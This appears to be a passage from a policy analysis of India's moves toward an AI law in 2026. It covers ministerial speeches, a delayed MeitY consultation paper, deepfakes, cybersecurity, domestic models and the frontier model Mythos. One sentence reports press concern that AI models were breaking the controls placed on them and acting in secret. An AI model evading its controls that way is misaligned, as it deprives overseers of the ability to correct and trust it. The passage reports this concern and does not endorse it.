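Three members also put forward private bills on children's safety online, though Nadkarni did not expect Parliament to take them up. She mentions no question about Mythos or attacks on banks in her account of the session, but she was selecting highlights for privacy professionals, so members may have asked about either.

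### The October speeches

At the Indian launch of the World Development Report on 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, saying he would ask the department to produce it. He called safety its most important subject. *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that he called deepfakes a major focus and a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society". The paper would also cover cybersecurity, psychological disorders, skilling, and ways to keep any section of society from falling behind. He wanted industry to take the main responsibility for these risks. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) lists similar themes.

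The paper would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Such a framework pairs legal duties with technical tools. A duty to label fake videos, for example, does little good unless software can attach the labels and detect fake videos that lack them. Vaishnaw had used this idea before Mythos. NDTV (2025) reported that at the NDTV World Summit in October 2025 he promised rules on deepfakes and said that nobody could regulate AI "simply by passing a law".

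He returned to the same summit on 23 October 2026 and said the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). The word suggests that the risks had built up over time and that no single event led to the decision. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he did not say what had prompted the change.

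Vaishnaw mentioned banking, finance and insurance in that speech, but as industries that were adopting AI quickly. He also wanted human oversight of AI systems and their uses. He came closest to raising a concern about frontier models when he urged the countries with the leading AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology.

Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), a Telugu newspaper report whose title means "A law to regulate AI?", gave the reason he had left out: it opened with worldwide concern that models were breaking the controls placed on them and acting in secret. That concern is about models acting on their own, whereas the official who spoke to Mint in April was worried about what a model could do to critical sectors.

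### Which concerns recur

The table lists the reasons that press accounts attribute to each official. It leaves out context that reporters added.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Frontier models | Risk to a sector | Deepfakes | Jobs | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Vaishnaw | No | No | No | No | The IT Act is outdated |
| 3 July | Krishnan | Not named; "new threats" in general | No | Yes, but existing law had coped | Yes, but existing law had coped | Cybersecurity |
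| 9 July | Krishnan | No | No | No | No | None reported |
| July–August | Prasada | No | No | No | No | Chatbots' legal status |
| 8 October | Vaishnaw | No | No | Yes | Yes, through skilling | Safety, cybersecurity, psychological harm |
| 23 October | Vaishnaw | Indirectly, through evaluation | No; finance named as a fast adopter | No | No | Human oversight |
| 6 December | MeitY | Yes, to explain a delay | No | No | No | None reported |

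In the official explanations for a law, deepfakes, jobs and cybersecurity each came up twice. Energy never came up, and finance came up once, but not as a sector at risk. Officials therefore did not repeat the argument that Mint's source had made in April.

Officials could have had Mythos partly in mind when they spoke of "cybersecurity", but the word also covers fraud, ransomware and hijacked rickshaws. IBM's 2026 report on data breaches, which Nadkarni cites, classified 26% of malicious breaches in India as AI-generated and put the average cost of a breach at a record 255 million rupees. Figures like these could have alarmed officials who weren't thinking about any particular model.

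Deccan Chronicle's *Vaishnaw Warns Of Global Turbulence From AI Disruptions, Financial Risks* (2026), published on 14 October, does not concern Mythos. The financial risk Vaishnaw had in mind was high debt in developed economies. The headline is easy to misread because it mentions AI and financial risks together, and Mint's official had linked the two.

### The late consultation paper

The paper had not appeared by 6 December, four weeks after Vaishnaw's deadline. Hindustan Times reported that day that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. No other official statement in the table explicitly connects frontier models with the progress of AI regulation.

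The newspaper reported that the delay came "amid global concerns over AI and encryption". Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and banks rely on it for almost everything they do online. Mythos's attack on HAWK in July had added to concern about cryptography, but HAWK is a signature scheme and does not encrypt anything. It is also unclear why concerns about encryption would delay a paper about deepfakes, user harm and skilling. If the ministry had planned to recommend particular methods of protecting data, it might have wanted to check that they were still safe.

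There are more ordinary explanations. Vaishnaw's words on 8 October suggest that he had not yet formally asked his department for the paper, and a month is a short time to write one on six or seven large subjects. By 23 October, two weeks before his original deadline, he was promising it in the "coming weeks" without giving a date.

The government was also late with another AI paper. A committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and said a second would follow in two months. In October 2026, about eight months after that deadline, it had still not prepared the second paper, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). So a four-week delay to the other paper needs no special explanation.

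MeitY's explanation could still be true. A cybersecurity chapter drafted in October might well have been out of date by December. If new models caused the delay, the published paper should contain something substantial about them that was missing from Vaishnaw's list of 8 October, such as duties to test a model before release or to report what it can do. If the paper covers only deepfakes, user harm and skilling, the explanation will look like an excuse.

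### What the AIGEG and the TPEC produced

Neither body seems to have published anything by early December, and there is no public record of a recommendation, a meeting or any part of the ten-year roadmap on jobs. When Nadkarni reviewed the government's progress in August, she described the two bodies as part of the structure a law would build on, but reported no work by either.

The two bodies may have been active in private, since advice to ministers often stays confidential. Krishnan belongs to both, so he could have consulted them before speaking in July. After the February summit, ministries had also sent in about 762 suggestions for using AI, which would have given the AIGEG a lot to sort through.

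But the public steps towards a law all came from the minister and his ministry. Vaishnaw chairs the AIGEG, yet in October he said he would ask "the department" for the consultation paper. Mint's sources had said in April that the TPEC's advice might depart from the light-touch approach. Policy did move that way, but there is no evidence that the committee's advice caused the change. The founding of the two bodies is a poor measure of how much Mythos changed Indian policy, since the government moved towards a law without visibly using them.

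### The debate over a dedicated law

Vaishnaw himself once defended the light-touch approach in Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*. "Whenever there is a trade-off, we consciously tilt towards innovation," he said, contrasting this with Europe's preference for laws and regulatory bodies. A more practical argument is speed. MeitY made its draft rules on synthetic content binding in about four months, without a new act of Parliament. A statute takes longer to pass and to correct, which is a serious drawback when models can gain new abilities within weeks. If MeitY's excuse for its late discussion paper is true, the technology changed before the ministry could finish it, and an act would be even harder to finish in time.

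But rules cannot go further than the act they are made under. If the IT Act does not settle whether a chatbot's maker has safe harbour, faster rule-making under it may not either. Defenders of the light-touch approach can answer that Parliament could add a clause to the Act. Nadkarni thought in July that the proposed law might be part of a long-planned overhaul of the Act. If so, the two camps disagree less than they seem to.

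Supporters of a dedicated law can point to the courts, which are making policy one case at a time. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to wrongdoing over an ethanol programme, and asked why people had to go to court to get clearly abusive material taken down. Few victims have a cabinet minister's means of doing so. Nadkarni argues that a central law could bring some order to the accumulated principles, sector rules and judgments. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *The door is open* (2026) goes further and describes legislation as a chance for India to set an example for AI governance in emerging economies.

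These are good arguments for settling who is liable for chatbots and fake images. They are much less persuasive about Mythos, because an Indian act would not stop a foreign attacker. The act could require developers to submit models for testing, but the government was short of people able to run the tests. Going by IBM's figures, better defences may also do more good than a statute. Indian organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security had average breach costs of 213 million rupees, a third less than those without them, though some of that gap is probably because better-run companies buy better tools.

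Others think both camps are worrying about the wrong thing. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) quoted analysts who said India was not yet pushing the frontier of AI, so spreading the technology and managing its consequences were more immediate concerns. The Economic Survey had made a similar case about workers in January. Multinationals' service centres in India employ about 2.36 million professionals, according to an industry report cited by Nadkarni. They do much of their work on computers, where AI is improving fastest. A Nasscom study classed nearly 70% of India's early-career technology workers as proficient with AI, but only about 23% as "AI-native", meaning they can build and supervise such systems.

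Putting workers first still requires dealing with hacking, though. An attack that stopped digital payments for a few days would hurt street vendors and day labourers at least as much as bank employees. Retraining requires money, teachers and some idea of which jobs will exist, but it doesn't require a law on AI, and a consultation paper about regulation is an odd place to plan it.

The last group cares most about dependence on foreign companies. The June shutdown gave it a strong argument, since no Indian statute can keep a service running if Washington orders the developer to turn it off. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported on 9 November that officials wanted critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to use Indian models, and that the government might tell critical central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely.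 The government had approved 20 domestic models from 12 startups under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth 10,372 crore (about 104 billion) rupees.

An official told the newspaper that some of these models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, but the report cites no test to support the figure. The models may also be much worse than frontier models at building exploits, a gap that neither this figure nor Krishnan's similar estimate in July would show. A department that defends itself with a weaker model is at a disadvantage against any attacker who uses a stronger one.

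The government seemed to see this too. Six days before the Business Standard report, IT ministry sources had said that CERT-In finally had access to Mythos. The two policies can coexist if CERT-In tests ordinary software with Mythos while the armed forces keep their secrets on Indian systems. But officials would have to decide which policy applies to banks and power companies, which the November report does not mention.

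### Reading April from December

The government's later conduct confirmed what the official told Mint, that an AI law was possible. The later record is much less clear about why the government acted in April.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Mythos influenced the April decisions, and then learns that ministers called for a law. How much this should change their estimate depends on how likely ministers were to call for one if Mythos had not influenced those decisions. The numbers below are only illustrative.

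| Chance of a call for a law if Mythos had influenced April | Chance if it had not | Revised estimate that it had |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 73% |
| 80% | 60% | 57% |

The second row seems closer to the truth. Between April and October the government also faced unanswered questions about chatbot liability, many deepfake cases, the American shutdown of Mythos 5, and a dispute with Meta over advertisements containing child sexual abuse material. Any of these could have made a law more attractive to ministers who had given Mythos little thought in April. The December statement about advanced models is even weaker evidence, because by then officials had eight months of new developments to react to.

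The ministers' silence about Mythos between June and October is not conclusive either. India was asking Anthropic and Washington for access to the model during those months, and naming it as a reason for regulation might have made the talks harder. MeitY first publicly linked advanced models to the proposed law a month after CERT-In got access, which fits this explanation. But Krishnan discussed Mythos openly in July when the subject was access or export controls, so tact can explain only part of the silence.
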